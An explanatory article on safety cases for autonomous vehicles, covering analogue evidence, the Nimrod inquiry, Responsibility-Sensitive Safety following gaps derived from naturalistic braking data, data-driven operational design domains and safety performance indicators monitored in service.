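# Real-world data and stand-in evidence in safety cases for autonomous systems

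## What is a safety case, and why does it need data from the real world?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write them in the nuclear, rail, oil, defence and car industries, including for driverless vehicles. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Older safety law mostly told firms which precautions to take, whereas a safety-case regime requires the operator to find the hazards and show how it controls them. The reason given in the UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* is that the operator is the one who understands the system. European type approval now requires such an argument for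 automated vehicles, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### A shuttle at a crossing

Suppose a town wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop that passes one marked pedestrian crossing. The developer's *claim* is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for people at that crossing. A claim is a statement that evidence or further claims must support, and this one depends on two further claims, that the shuttle detects anyone who may step out and that it can stop in time. The *context* defines the claim's scope, which here is a particular route, a top speed of 25 km/h, daylight and no snow. For *evidence*, the developer has brake tests on a closed track and trials in which the sensors had to detect dummies near the kerb. If the tests show a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the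 shuttle needs about 11.5 metres to stop from top speed. At that speed, it covers this distance in about 1.7 seconds.

The *argument* explains why those results support the claim. The software brakes whenever it sees someone within 3 metres of the kerb. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers less than 2.5 metres in 1.7 seconds. So someone walking from more than 3 metres from the kerb cannot reach the road before the shuttle reaches the crossing, and the shuttle will already have stopped for anyone nearer. The argument relies on an *assumption*, which is something the case takes as true without proving it there. The assumption is that people come to the crossing at walking pace. A child on a scooter doing 4 metres per second covers nearly 7 metres in the same time, so the conclusion can be wrong even if the brake tests are flawless.

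Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work in the 1990s shaped the modern form of the safety case, held that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that evidence needs an argument to explain it. The underlying model dates from the 1950s, when the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the data behind a claim from the *warrant*, the reason for thinking that the data bear on the claim. Hawkins uses this to distinguish two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a shuttle hitting somebody. An undercutting challenge, such as a count of scooters at the crossing, gives a reason to doubt that the data support the claim, without showing that the claim is false.

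The developer could put a camera at the kerb and count scooters before launch, but no camera can record in advance how people will behave towards the shuttle once it is there. Children may start jumping out in front of it because they have learned that it always stops. Somebody still has to decide whether to launch, so a safety case written before deployment is a forecast. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a model argument whose top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life, but the guidance covers only work that developers do before deployment. Some of the evidence cannot exist by then. For example, Hawkins includes in an argument about an insulin pump the claim that patients use the pump as the user's guide describes. Audits of real use would support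 that claim, but nobody can carry them out until patients are using the pumps.

The gap between what designers expect and what a vehicle encounters is especially wide on public roads. Loba and colleagues use the term "open context" for an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or changes too much. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) has asked whether this breaks the usual definition of a safety case, which refers to a "given" operating environment, since vehicles on the road keep encountering obstacles and other vehicle types that nobody anticipated.

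### Domains, levels and standards

Developers make the forecast more manageable by limiting the conditions it has to cover. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, times) in which a system is designed to work. For trucks that drive themselves between freight depots, Loba and colleagues sketch a domain that includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. The exclusion helps only if the truck can recognise heavy snow. Their argument must therefore also claim that the truck classifies snowfall correctly, detects that it has left its domain, and then carries out a manoeuvre that brings it to a state of minimal risk. They treat such exits as inevitable. In service, a safety performance indicator (a measure with a threshold, tied to a claim) could track how often the truck fails to recognise heavy snow. In an ordinary vehicle, the driver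 deals with all this. Koopman (2025) therefore holds that a case for an autonomous system is incomplete until it establishes who or what handles a departure from the stated environment, and who or what prevents misuse.

The Society of Automotive Engineers grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human constantly watches the road. At level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. A level 4 system needs no human fallback inside its domain, and a level 5 system has no domain limits. The shuttle is a level 4 vehicle. The levels do not rank systems by risk. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, think that shared control around levels 2 and 3 may be riskier than level 4 or 5, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over from it. They would rather analyse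 which tasks fall to the human and which to the system than rely on the labels.

Three standards matter most for road vehicles. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor on the shuttle. Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that it requires a safety case. In the experience of Loba and colleagues, many carmakers write that case last by compiling documents they already have, although the standard allows them to revisit earlier steps. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian against a low sun. It also requires manufacturers to set up ways of keeping risk within reasonable bounds during field operation, which takes data from vehicles in service.

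UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. According to one reading that Loba and colleagues cite, developers should build the product on the safety case, whereas ISO 26262 lets them add the case just before deployment. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the standards, like their own method, are imprecise about how much evidence is enough.

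### Arguing from an analogue

The best evidence for the shuttle would be several years of driverless service on that very loop. Before launch there is none, so the developer borrows from something similar. An *analogue* is a system, population, setting or model whose record somebody uses as evidence about a different one. For the shuttle it might be the same model in another town, the same vehicle with an attendant on board, bus drivers on the same streets, or a simulation of the crossing. Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, count simulation, field testing and "proven in use" (an appeal to a component's good record in earlier service) among the common ways of arguing that an autonomous system is safe. Where the evidence comes from an analogue, the inference has the same form:

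1. A was safe.
2. B resembles A.
3. So B will be safe.

The argument depends mostly on its second line. Any two vehicles are alike in countless respects, so that line is useful only if it means that B shares whatever kept A safe. To assert that, the developer has to know what kept A safe. London's Docklands Light Railway runs trains without drivers, and McDermid and colleagues observe that systems of this kind have good safety records. They attribute this to physical controls that keep people off the tracks and signalling that governs the movement of trains. The shuttle has neither on an open street, so its developer can learn very little from the railway's record.

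An inference of this form can go wrong because A's record is wrong. Perhaps operators did not report minor collisions, or the record is too short to contain a rare one. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, name the case where a record looks clean because nobody counted the failures. The inference can also go wrong, however good the record, because A and B differ in a way that matters to safety. Koopman, Kane and Black's classic example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 because of the unit's earlier service and broke up soon after its first launch in 1996. In Toulmin's terms, the first problem is in the data and the second is in the warrant. The remedies also differ, because another million kilometres of driving can strengthen A's record but does not make A more like B.

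Analogues provide stronger support for adding a hazard than for ruling one out. In the insulin pump example, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients react to the materials, a hazard missing from the developer's list. Hawkins treats this as evidence that the list is incomplete, and the developer adds the hazard. A few allergic patients are enough to justify that step. Inferring that a new pump is harmless because many users of an old one were unharmed would require a much stronger argument about materials and patients.

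### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case, completed in 2005, had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), from the inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that it was of little value and had missed the key dangers. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

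That is an argument by analogue, which uses the fleet's past as a stand-in for its future, and it failed on both counts. The first failure was in the record. The manufacturer, which wrote the case, estimated the likelihood of a fuel-coupling leak as one in a million flying hours and cited in-service data for it. The Military Aviation Authority contrasts this estimate with the inquiry's figures of 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the manufacturer meant a rate per aircraft, about 3,000 Nimrods would have to fly continuously to produce one leak a fortnight.

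The aircraft's use and condition had also changed. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes an ageing fleet that flew much more from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, while the ministry kept postponing its retirement. The fuel most likely overflowed from a valve during refuelling in flight, and crews had seen fuel escape from that valve before. The ignition source was a hot-air pipe. According to the safety case, it carried air only during engine start, but crews used it throughout the flight for extra air conditioning. The manufacturer had also credited the compartment with a fire detection and suppression system that it did not have. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed, which would make this the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses in cars.

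Haddon-Cave lists "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the general faults of military safety cases, because their writers argue that an aircraft is safe and do not ask what might make it unsafe. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the same objection to safety cases in general. Hobbs reports research findings that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of this bias. Independent review may not remove it. An opponent of a US safety-case regime, writing on a system-safety mailing list under the subject line *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, argued that reviewers share the bias of the people who write the cases, and preferred prescriptive rules based on historical precedent.

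Nimrod shows that a safety case can fail badly, but one notorious failure cannot show how often this happens. Leveson has also written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson calls this a bold statement in *Review of Leveson Paper*. The claim alone proves little, because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any regime. A useful comparison would need an otherwise similar industry without safety cases.

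Nobody has made that comparison well. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research on whether safety cases are worth the money and effort, and judged the evidence poor. The main study, for NASA, relies on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. They describe reports of big projects that used safety cases as "little more than detailed anecdotes". All three work at York, where much of the method originated, so this is an uncomfortable finding for them to publish. They add that weak evidence doesn't show that safety cases have no benefit, and that most other safety activities would fare no better under the same test. They think the important question is whether a safety case works better than the alternatives, and where. They outline a study that would compare safety cases with a plain hazard log and with the paperwork for an aviation software standard,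 by counting safety events over five years of operation. They doubt that industry would pay for it.

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept the criticism but blame how the method is practised. Haddon-Cave himself still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the ministry keep them, rename them "Risk Cases", write them in-house and give front-line operators and maintainers a major role. Habli and colleagues find the worry about confirmation bias credible, but reject the premise that engineers only ever write the case once the design is finished. Hawkins, one of those colleagues, gives the fullest reply, which would have developers stop at every level of the argument and look for ways it could be false. They then rebut the challenge, change the design, add grounds for confidence, add an argument about how people operate the system, or set up monitoring to catch contrary evidence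 in service.

This discipline is sensible, but so far its only support is a simplified worked example. It also asks the people most exposed to the bias to argue against their own case before an independent reviewer sees it. Monitoring depends least on what they can imagine, because someone using a pump can report a hazard that nobody had listed. Someone still has to check the safety case's claims against such reports. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew about its leaks but had no part in writing its safety case.

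## Which assumptions does the case rest on, and which data tests each one?

As with the Nimrod, the people who write a driverless vehicle's safety case may not be the ones who see it in daily use. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study for the UK Department for Transport, recommends that the manufacturer of a low-speed automated vehicle submit a safety case for the system and the operator submit another for the place where it runs. The manufacturer could then assume that somebody cleans the cameras every morning, when only the operator's depot staff know whether anybody does. The study recommends collecting data from vehicles in service to validate such assumptions. Somebody must first work out which data test each assumption and who has them.

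### Why a count of miles is not enough

Developers often report the distance driven and the number of crashes. The crash rate, crashes divided by distance, means little without a rule for which events to count, a suitable denominator (miles, hours or encounters) and a description of the driving conditions.

Suppose the shuttle has passed its crossing 10,000 times without hitting anyone. The doubtful assumption is that people arrive at walking pace. If a child on a scooter turned up once in every 2,000 passes, the shuttle met only about five. If a school then opens nearby and scooters turn up once in every 50 passes, the shuttle will meet about 200 in the next 10,000. The operator can learn almost nothing about those 200 encounters from a record that includes only five. To get a better estimate of the risk, the developer can multiply the exposure to each hazard (how often the shuttle meets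 it) by the chance of harm per encounter, then add up the results. When the school opens, the developer can update the exposure to scooters and keep the rest of the estimate.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that a developer can accumulate easy miles on empty roads. It also estimates that a purely statistical argument would require 30 billion miles of driving if the target is a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of an unsafe decision that leads to a death. Changing a single line of the planning software would restart the count.

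Exposure is much easier to measure. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (De Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) used recordings from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, which gave 63 hours of data on urban roads, rural roads and highways. Software tagged what the surrounding vehicles were doing and searched for combinations of tags. It found 1,300 occasions when the vehicle ahead slowed down (about 20.6 an hour), 297 when another vehicle cut in (about 4.7 an hour), and 291 when the car came up behind a slower one (about 4.6 an hour).

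These figures apply to an automated car only if the recordings come from the conditions in its operational design domain. Even then, they partly reflect how the twenty people drove, because a car that leaves a long gap will probably have more vehicles cut in front of it.

### Seven assumptions

Most safety cases for driverless vehicles make the following assumptions in some form.

| What the case assumes | Data that would test it | Who holds the data | How a false assumption would show |
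|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous conditions are as rare as the case states | Counts of each condition per hour, mile or trip, with place, time and weather | Developer; road authorities; weather services | Vehicles meet scooters, cut-ins or flooded roads more often than the case allows |
| The vehicle stays inside its operational design domain and notices when it leaves | The vehicle's own log of road, light and weather, set against outside records | Developer; operator; road authorities; weather services | The vehicle drives on normally where outside records show heavy snow |
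| Other road users keep within assumed limits | Speeds, braking and reaction times of nearby people and vehicles | Developer; universities with drone or roadside recordings | Somebody brakes harder or steps out faster than the limit, usually without a crash |
| Sensors and perception detect what matters in time | Missed, late and false detections, judged against a second source | Developer; sensor supplier | People first appear in the log much closer than they should |
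| Human help arrives in time | Time from request to useful answer, with queues and dropped connections | Operator; mobile network company | Waiting times jump when many vehicles ask at once |
| Safeguards fail independently | Time-stamped faults and misses of each safeguard in the same events | Developer; suppliers; workshop | Two safeguards fail together more often than their separate rates predict |
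| The world and the software stay the same | Software versions, map changes, repairs, and every measure above month by month | Developer; operator; road authorities | A rate shifts after an update, a new road layout or a change of season |

The developer appears in most rows, which makes testing easier but makes the results harder for others to check. It also leaves gaps in the evidence. For example, if a vehicle misclassifies heavy snow as light snow, its log will show light snow, so the error can't be found without a separate source such as a weather station's record.

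The same difficulty is worse for perception. In its study, HORIBA MIRA asks for figures on sensitivity (the share of real objects that the system detects), specificity (how well it avoids false alarms) and errors in position and speed. It also recommends that testers count a failure to detect a pedestrian as a near miss even if the pedestrian never steps into the road. Such failures are far more frequent than collisions, so they expose a fault sooner. But if the system never detects a pedestrian, its list of detections has no entry for that person, so somebody has to find the miss by checking another sensor's data or having people label the raw video. Late detections are easier to find because the developer can replay the log backwards from the moment the system detected the person.

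For remote help, the study takes the cautious position that a vehicle must stay safe even when wireless signals are lost or corrupted. An operator who meets that requirement needs timely help mainly to clear the road, and the wait on the worst day matters more than the average wait.

Small numbers can be most misleading for the independence assumption. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if half of each sensor's misses fall in heavy rain, which accounts for 1% of encounters, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 40,000, although neither sensor's overall miss rate has changed. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, tells applicants who duplicate a function to check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. The developer needs both sensors'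 results for the same encounters to check this, because two separate averages would not show the effect of rain.

### The car ahead

The assumption about how other road users behave is a good worked example, because engineers have expressed it as a formula and others have measured the formula's inputs.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, lists the minimum assumptions a developer must make about other road users in common situations. These situations include following another vehicle, passing a pedestrian on the pavement and approaching a junction with a blocked view. As IEEE (2022) explains in slides on the near-final draft, the working group asked, for each situation and type of road user, which properties of that user's movement could bring a collision closer. Each of these properties has a bound. When one vehicle follows another, the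 relevant bound is on how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the bounds cover speed, rate of turning and reaction time.

The bounds must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the draft defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard specifies which quantities to bound, but developers choose the values. IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find, update and validate those values.

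Published measurements don't determine which values to assume either. IEEE's *Literature Review on Kinematic Properties of Road Users* (2022) covers 30 documents. The slides reproduce some of its pedestrian speeds, which range from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. The higher figure is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinter. A car that allowed for someone running that fast from behind every parked van would hardly move, so the developer has to assume a lower maximum speed and accept that somebody may exceed it.

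Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns such bounds into driving rules. *On a Formal Model* introduced it in 2017, and Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye were using it in a test fleet two years later. Its rule for following another car gives the smallest safe gap:

d = vr·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − vf²/(2·b_max)

- d is the gap between the front of the following car and the rear of the car ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, the rule sets d to zero.
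- vr and vf are the speeds of the rear (following) car and the front car.
- ρ is the response time, from the moment the front car brakes until the rear car does.
- a is the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the front car will apply.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the rear car can use as well. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the sum is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or 40.4 m.

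If the car ahead can brake at 9 m/s², its stopping distance falls from 25 to 22.2 m and the safe gap becomes 43.2 m. A following car that has kept a gap of 40.4 m is then 2.8 m short. In the worst case, where the following car was accelerating and then brakes at exactly 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car ahead at about 17 km/h. If it brakes at 4.3 m/s² instead, it stops in time. Most breaches of the assumption about the lead car's braking will therefore end without a crash, so a crash count is a poor test of it. A log of how hard the cars ahead actually braked would record every breach.

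*On a Formal Model* states that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". The mathematics is still correct, but it no longer describes what happens on the road. A developer can't solve this by choosing a very large b_max, because the rule would then treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary. In the example, that would require a gap of 65.4 m, which would frustrate other drivers. The paper proposes that regulators choose the values. According to the IEEE slides, a German regulation lets developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to a gap of 45.4 m.

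The gap depends even more on the following car's own brakes. Lowering b_min from 4 to 3 m/s² raises the gap to 58.8 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists reasons a car may brake worse than its designers expect, including overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope and a tight bend. The workshop holds data on some of these conditions, and the vehicle's log holds data on others.

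The developer must first decide what b_min stands for. Koopman and his co-authors define it as the car's minimum braking capability. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, defines it as the hardest comfortable braking, which leaves emergency braking in reserve. A log of ordinary stops can show that the car brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s² when the rule requires it, but not how hard the car can brake with worn brakes on a wet hill.

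### What recorded driving does to the guarantee

Researchers have tried to find b_max in naturalistic driving data, meaning recordings of people driving normally. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the IEEE 2846 procedure to a drone recording of the university campus in Aachen. In just under three hours of footage, they found 328 cases of one vehicle following another. They took the hardest braking in the sample, 2.01 m/s², as the bound.

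*Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) sets each driver's braking limit at the level that driver exceeds 2.5% of the time when braking. The limits average 2.81 m/s² on highways and 2.64 m/s² on local roads, with a longer tail on highways.

De Gelder and Op den Camp choose limits so that the number of slowdowns per hour, multiplied by the share beyond the limits, equals the rate of breaches the developer can tolerate. With 20.6 slowdowns an hour and a tolerable rate of one breach in ten hours, the limits must cover 99.51% of slowdowns. They estimate the distribution in two ways. One smooths all the recorded values into a continuous curve. The other fits a standard curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to the hardest tenth only.

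They measure the average deceleration over a whole slowdown. For a full stop, this average suits the RSS formula, which depends on the distance the front car covers, not its peak braking. The table below shows the worked example recalculated with each limit, with everything else unchanged.

| Basis for the limit | Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead (m/s²) | Gap needed at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
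| Highest value on the campus (Certad and colleagues) | 2.01 | 1.5 |
| Tail fit, one breach in 10 hours (de Gelder and Op den Camp) | 2.34 | 2.0 |
| Average of drivers' highway limits (*Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*) | 2.81 | 3.0 |
| Smoothed curve, one breach in 10 hours (de Gelder and Op den Camp) | 3.01 | 3.8 |
| Tail fit, one breach in 100 hours (de Gelder and Op den Camp) | 3.36 | 6.3 |
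| Smoothed curve, one breach in 100 hours (de Gelder and Op den Camp) | 5.41 | 28.4 |
| Worked example | 8 | 40.4 |
| German regulation | 10 | 45.4 |

The first five gaps include a correction from Koopman, Osyk and Weast. The original formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can give a gap that is too small, or zero, when the car ahead brakes more gently than the car behind. Koopman, Osyk and Weast noticed that the cars can collide while both are still moving. Their version also checks the moment when the two speeds become equal, which is when the cars are closest.

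Certad and colleagues offer their bounds to designers for setting safety limits. A designer who put this one into the formula would get a proof that it is safe to drive 1.5 m behind another car at 72 km/h. Nobody should drive that close, and Certad and colleagues do not suggest it. The campus has a speed limit of 50 km/h, and three hours is too short to catch many emergency stops. The highest value in a sample also tends to rise as the sample grows, so it is a bound only on what the drone filmed.

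Longer recordings help, but the guarantee depends on the tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest. De Gelder and Op den Camp's two methods use the same 63 hours of driving, yet their limits for one breach in 100 hours differ by 2 m/s². In the example, the tail fit's limit requires a gap of 6.3 m, and the smoothed curve's limit requires 28.4 m. One breach in 100 hours is also frequent for a company with a large fleet, since 1,000 cars each driving ten hours a day would meet 100 breaches daily.

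Extending the tail fit to the worked example's limit of 8 m/s² gives a very uncertain rate. The fit's shape parameter, γ, is estimated at 0.051 from about 130 slowdowns, and a larger γ means a thicker tail. At that estimate, a car ahead would slow down at more than 8 m/s² about once in 280,000 hours, or once a month for the same fleet. If γ were 0.1, it would happen once in 20,000 hours, or every other day. If γ were 0, it would happen once in 80 million hours, or every 22 years. With so few slowdowns, the standard error of γ is about 0.09, so the data are consistent with all three rates.

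Tyre grip limits how hard a car can brake. Koopman, Osyk and Weast think that most vehicles are not designed to brake above 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but they doubt that this holds for every vehicle on the road, since owners fit better brakes and tyres. A car can also stop without braking, by hitting something. The German value covers nearly all ordinary braking but does not cover a car that runs into a stationary lorry, for which the 65.4 m gap is the relevant one.

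One proposal for keeping a proof useful is to divide the operational design domain into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, with strict values for each. Within a region, the proof holds without any probabilities. This is a reasonable way to avoid driving everywhere as if on ice, but the safety case then depends heavily on the assumption that the car has picked the right region, which remains uncertain.

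### Defining the operating conditions from data

Experts usually write the operational design domain early in development by listing ranges for conditions such as speed, light and weather. They find it much harder to list which combinations of these conditions can occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the domain from records of operation.

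Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space with one axis for each parameter. The method places a smooth bump over every point, with a height of 1 at the centre, and makes the bump wider where other points are close by. For any new situation x, it combines the heights αᵢ(x) of all the bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))·(1 − α₂(x))· … ·(1 − α_N(x))

The score is near 1 close to any recorded situation and near 0 far from all of them. A situation counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers choose what share of genuine situations they are willing to exclude by mistake, and the method uses held-back records to set the threshold accordingly. If the engineers also have examples that definitely lie outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until those examples score low.

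Christensen and colleagues tested this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an experimental aircraft collision avoidance system, whose true domain they knew. They used 622,110 recorded situations for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. More than 99% of the test situations that the method admitted belonged to the domain. But with wrongful exclusions limited to 10%, it admitted only 59% of the test situations that belonged to the vertical domain and 46% of those that belonged to the horizontal one. The reason is again exposure, because the aircraft records did not cover large parts of the domain. The 10% limit applies to new situations that resemble the recorded ones, whereas the researchers spread half of their test situations evenly over the possible ranges and a little beyond.

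The method is good at excluding gaps in a domain. In one test, the researchers removed a region from the vertical domain. A convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around all the points, wrongly included 55% of situations from the removed region. The new method wrongly included 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from that region to exclude.

A domain of this kind describes the conditions a system has operated in. Christensen and colleagues point out that it includes dangerous conditions if they occur in the records and excludes harmless ones that do not. If a fleet habitually drove too fast in fog, fog would become part of its domain. Christensen and colleagues also have not tested what happens when conditions in service drift from those in development. The method is therefore more useful for noticing that a vehicle has entered unfamiliar conditions than for deciding whether it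 should be there. HORIBA MIRA's study separates these two questions by using "operational design domain" for what the designers intended and "target operating domain" for the actual route or area of a deployment.

European aviation has come closest to requiring applicants to compare their assumptions with data. In its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to identify the data they need to record in service, partly to check their assumptions about operating conditions. It also asks them to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods "to guarantee that design assumptions hold". EASA suggests collecting data on near misses as well as accidents, watching for trends that erode the safety margin, and repeating the original safety analysis with data from service.

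"Guarantee" is too strong. A metric can show that an assumption has failed, but a month of driving without a recorded failure does not prove that the next emergency stop will stay below 8 m/s². The paper is also guidance and sets no figures of its own. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance offers little help with turning assumptions about operation into requirements for a learned model. EASA (2026) has since released a third version for comment, extending the guidance to systems whose human user is remote or absent. Christensen and colleagues list counterparts to both objectives in that draft.

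To meet the objective for following distance, a developer would have to choose a measure, such as how many cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² per 1,000 hours, and say in advance how many would be too many.

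## How is an assumption turned into something measured in service?

A count of how often the cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² becomes a *safety performance indicator* when the developer gives it a threshold and ties it to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600 requires these indicators. The standard first used the term for any safety-related performance metric, which Koopman and Kane (2021) considered too general in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. Under their definition, which the standard now uses, somebody must measure the value in practice and compare it with the threshold, and a breach means a particular claim is false. For following distance, the threshold might be that cars ahead brake harder than 8 m/s² no more than once per 1,000 hours. If a fleet keeps recording three, its claim about safe gaps is false under this definition, even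 if nobody has crashed.

An ordinary performance figure lacks the threshold, the claim or both. How smoothly a vehicle corners matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Even a figure about a safety device is not an indicator by itself. Whether it is acceptable for one camera to miss 1% of objects depends on what the other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives.

Aviation has used the term longer, but more narrowly, for measures of flight operations and the safety management around them. Koopman and Kane also include measures of design and maintenance, such as serious defects per thousand lines of code or maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs.

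An indicator also differs from an alarm inside the vehicle, because the operator has to assess it using the whole fleet's history. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident in one vehicle does not disprove the claim, because it may be the one that the safety case allows. Chance also affects the fleet's total. If the true rate is exactly the permitted one, the fleet still has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 million km. Four or more would be much stronger evidence against the claim, since the chance of that is only 2%.

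### From a claim to a trigger

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the finished safety argument to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers have often relied on judgement or on whatever data they happened to have. For each part of the argument, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask what could happen in service to defeat it. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it or the step from the evidence to the claim. They record each hypothetical defeater before launch, along with the evidence that would show it had come true. They then decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what result should trigger action.

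The example is a vehicle's object detector. The developer argues that the detector passed its tests, the tests covered the operating conditions, the test vehicle matched the vehicles in service, and the development process was sound. The table gives some of the resulting triggers in simplified form.

| What the developer claims | What would defeat it | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
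| The detector works as well as it did in tests | It misses more pedestrians in service | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | Vehicles meet other conditions | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range of the test images |
| The test vehicle matches those in service | Somebody changes a sensor or processor | Vehicle change reports | Any report of a modification |
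| The approved software is running | A vehicle runs another version | Version numbers | A version that nobody has approved |
| The camera is properly calibrated | Calibration lapses | Maintenance records | More than six months since the last calibration |

Three of these five triggers depend on paperwork or version numbers, which are easy to check and can show that a claim has lapsed before any vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian.

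The first row is much harder to monitor, because the fleet has to count people it did not notice. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, discuss a vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its safety engineers want to monitor the probability that it misses someone, but no vehicle can measure that directly as it drives. The detector's builders may propose substitutes, such as how far several versions of the model disagree about a scene, or the weather, time of day and speed. Each substitute adds an assumption. Using disagreement, for example, assumes that the versions disagree more when they are more likely to be wrong. Versions trained on the same images may all make the same mistake, so the developer has to compare their disagreement with actual misses in labelled recordings.

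Hawkins and Ryan Conmy can set the threshold at 10% more misses than in the tests because their detector comfortably exceeded its requirement. A breach therefore gives warning while the detector still meets the requirement. This seems to conflict with Koopman and Kane's definition, in which a breach makes the claim false, but the developer can resolve the conflict by using two indicators, with a tighter limit for the claim that performance in service matches the tests and a looser one for the requirement itself.

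A 10% rise in the miss rate is hard to detect. Suppose the tests gave two misses per 1,000 miles. Even if nothing has changed, 32% of 1,000-mile stretches will contain three or more. To keep false alarms to 5%, the operator would have to collect data from about 135,000 miles before each comparison, which takes 100 vehicles about two weeks at 100 miles a day each. The comparison would still detect a true rise of 10% only about half the time.

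In a companion report to HORIBA MIRA's study, the transport research company TRL (2022) compares two ways to set the limits. Manufacturers can set limits for their own vehicle and its operational design domain, but then fleets are hard to compare. A regulator can set common limits for similar deployments, but small differences in conditions may change the risk a great deal. TRL suggests starting with the manufacturers' limits and moving to common ones as data accumulate.

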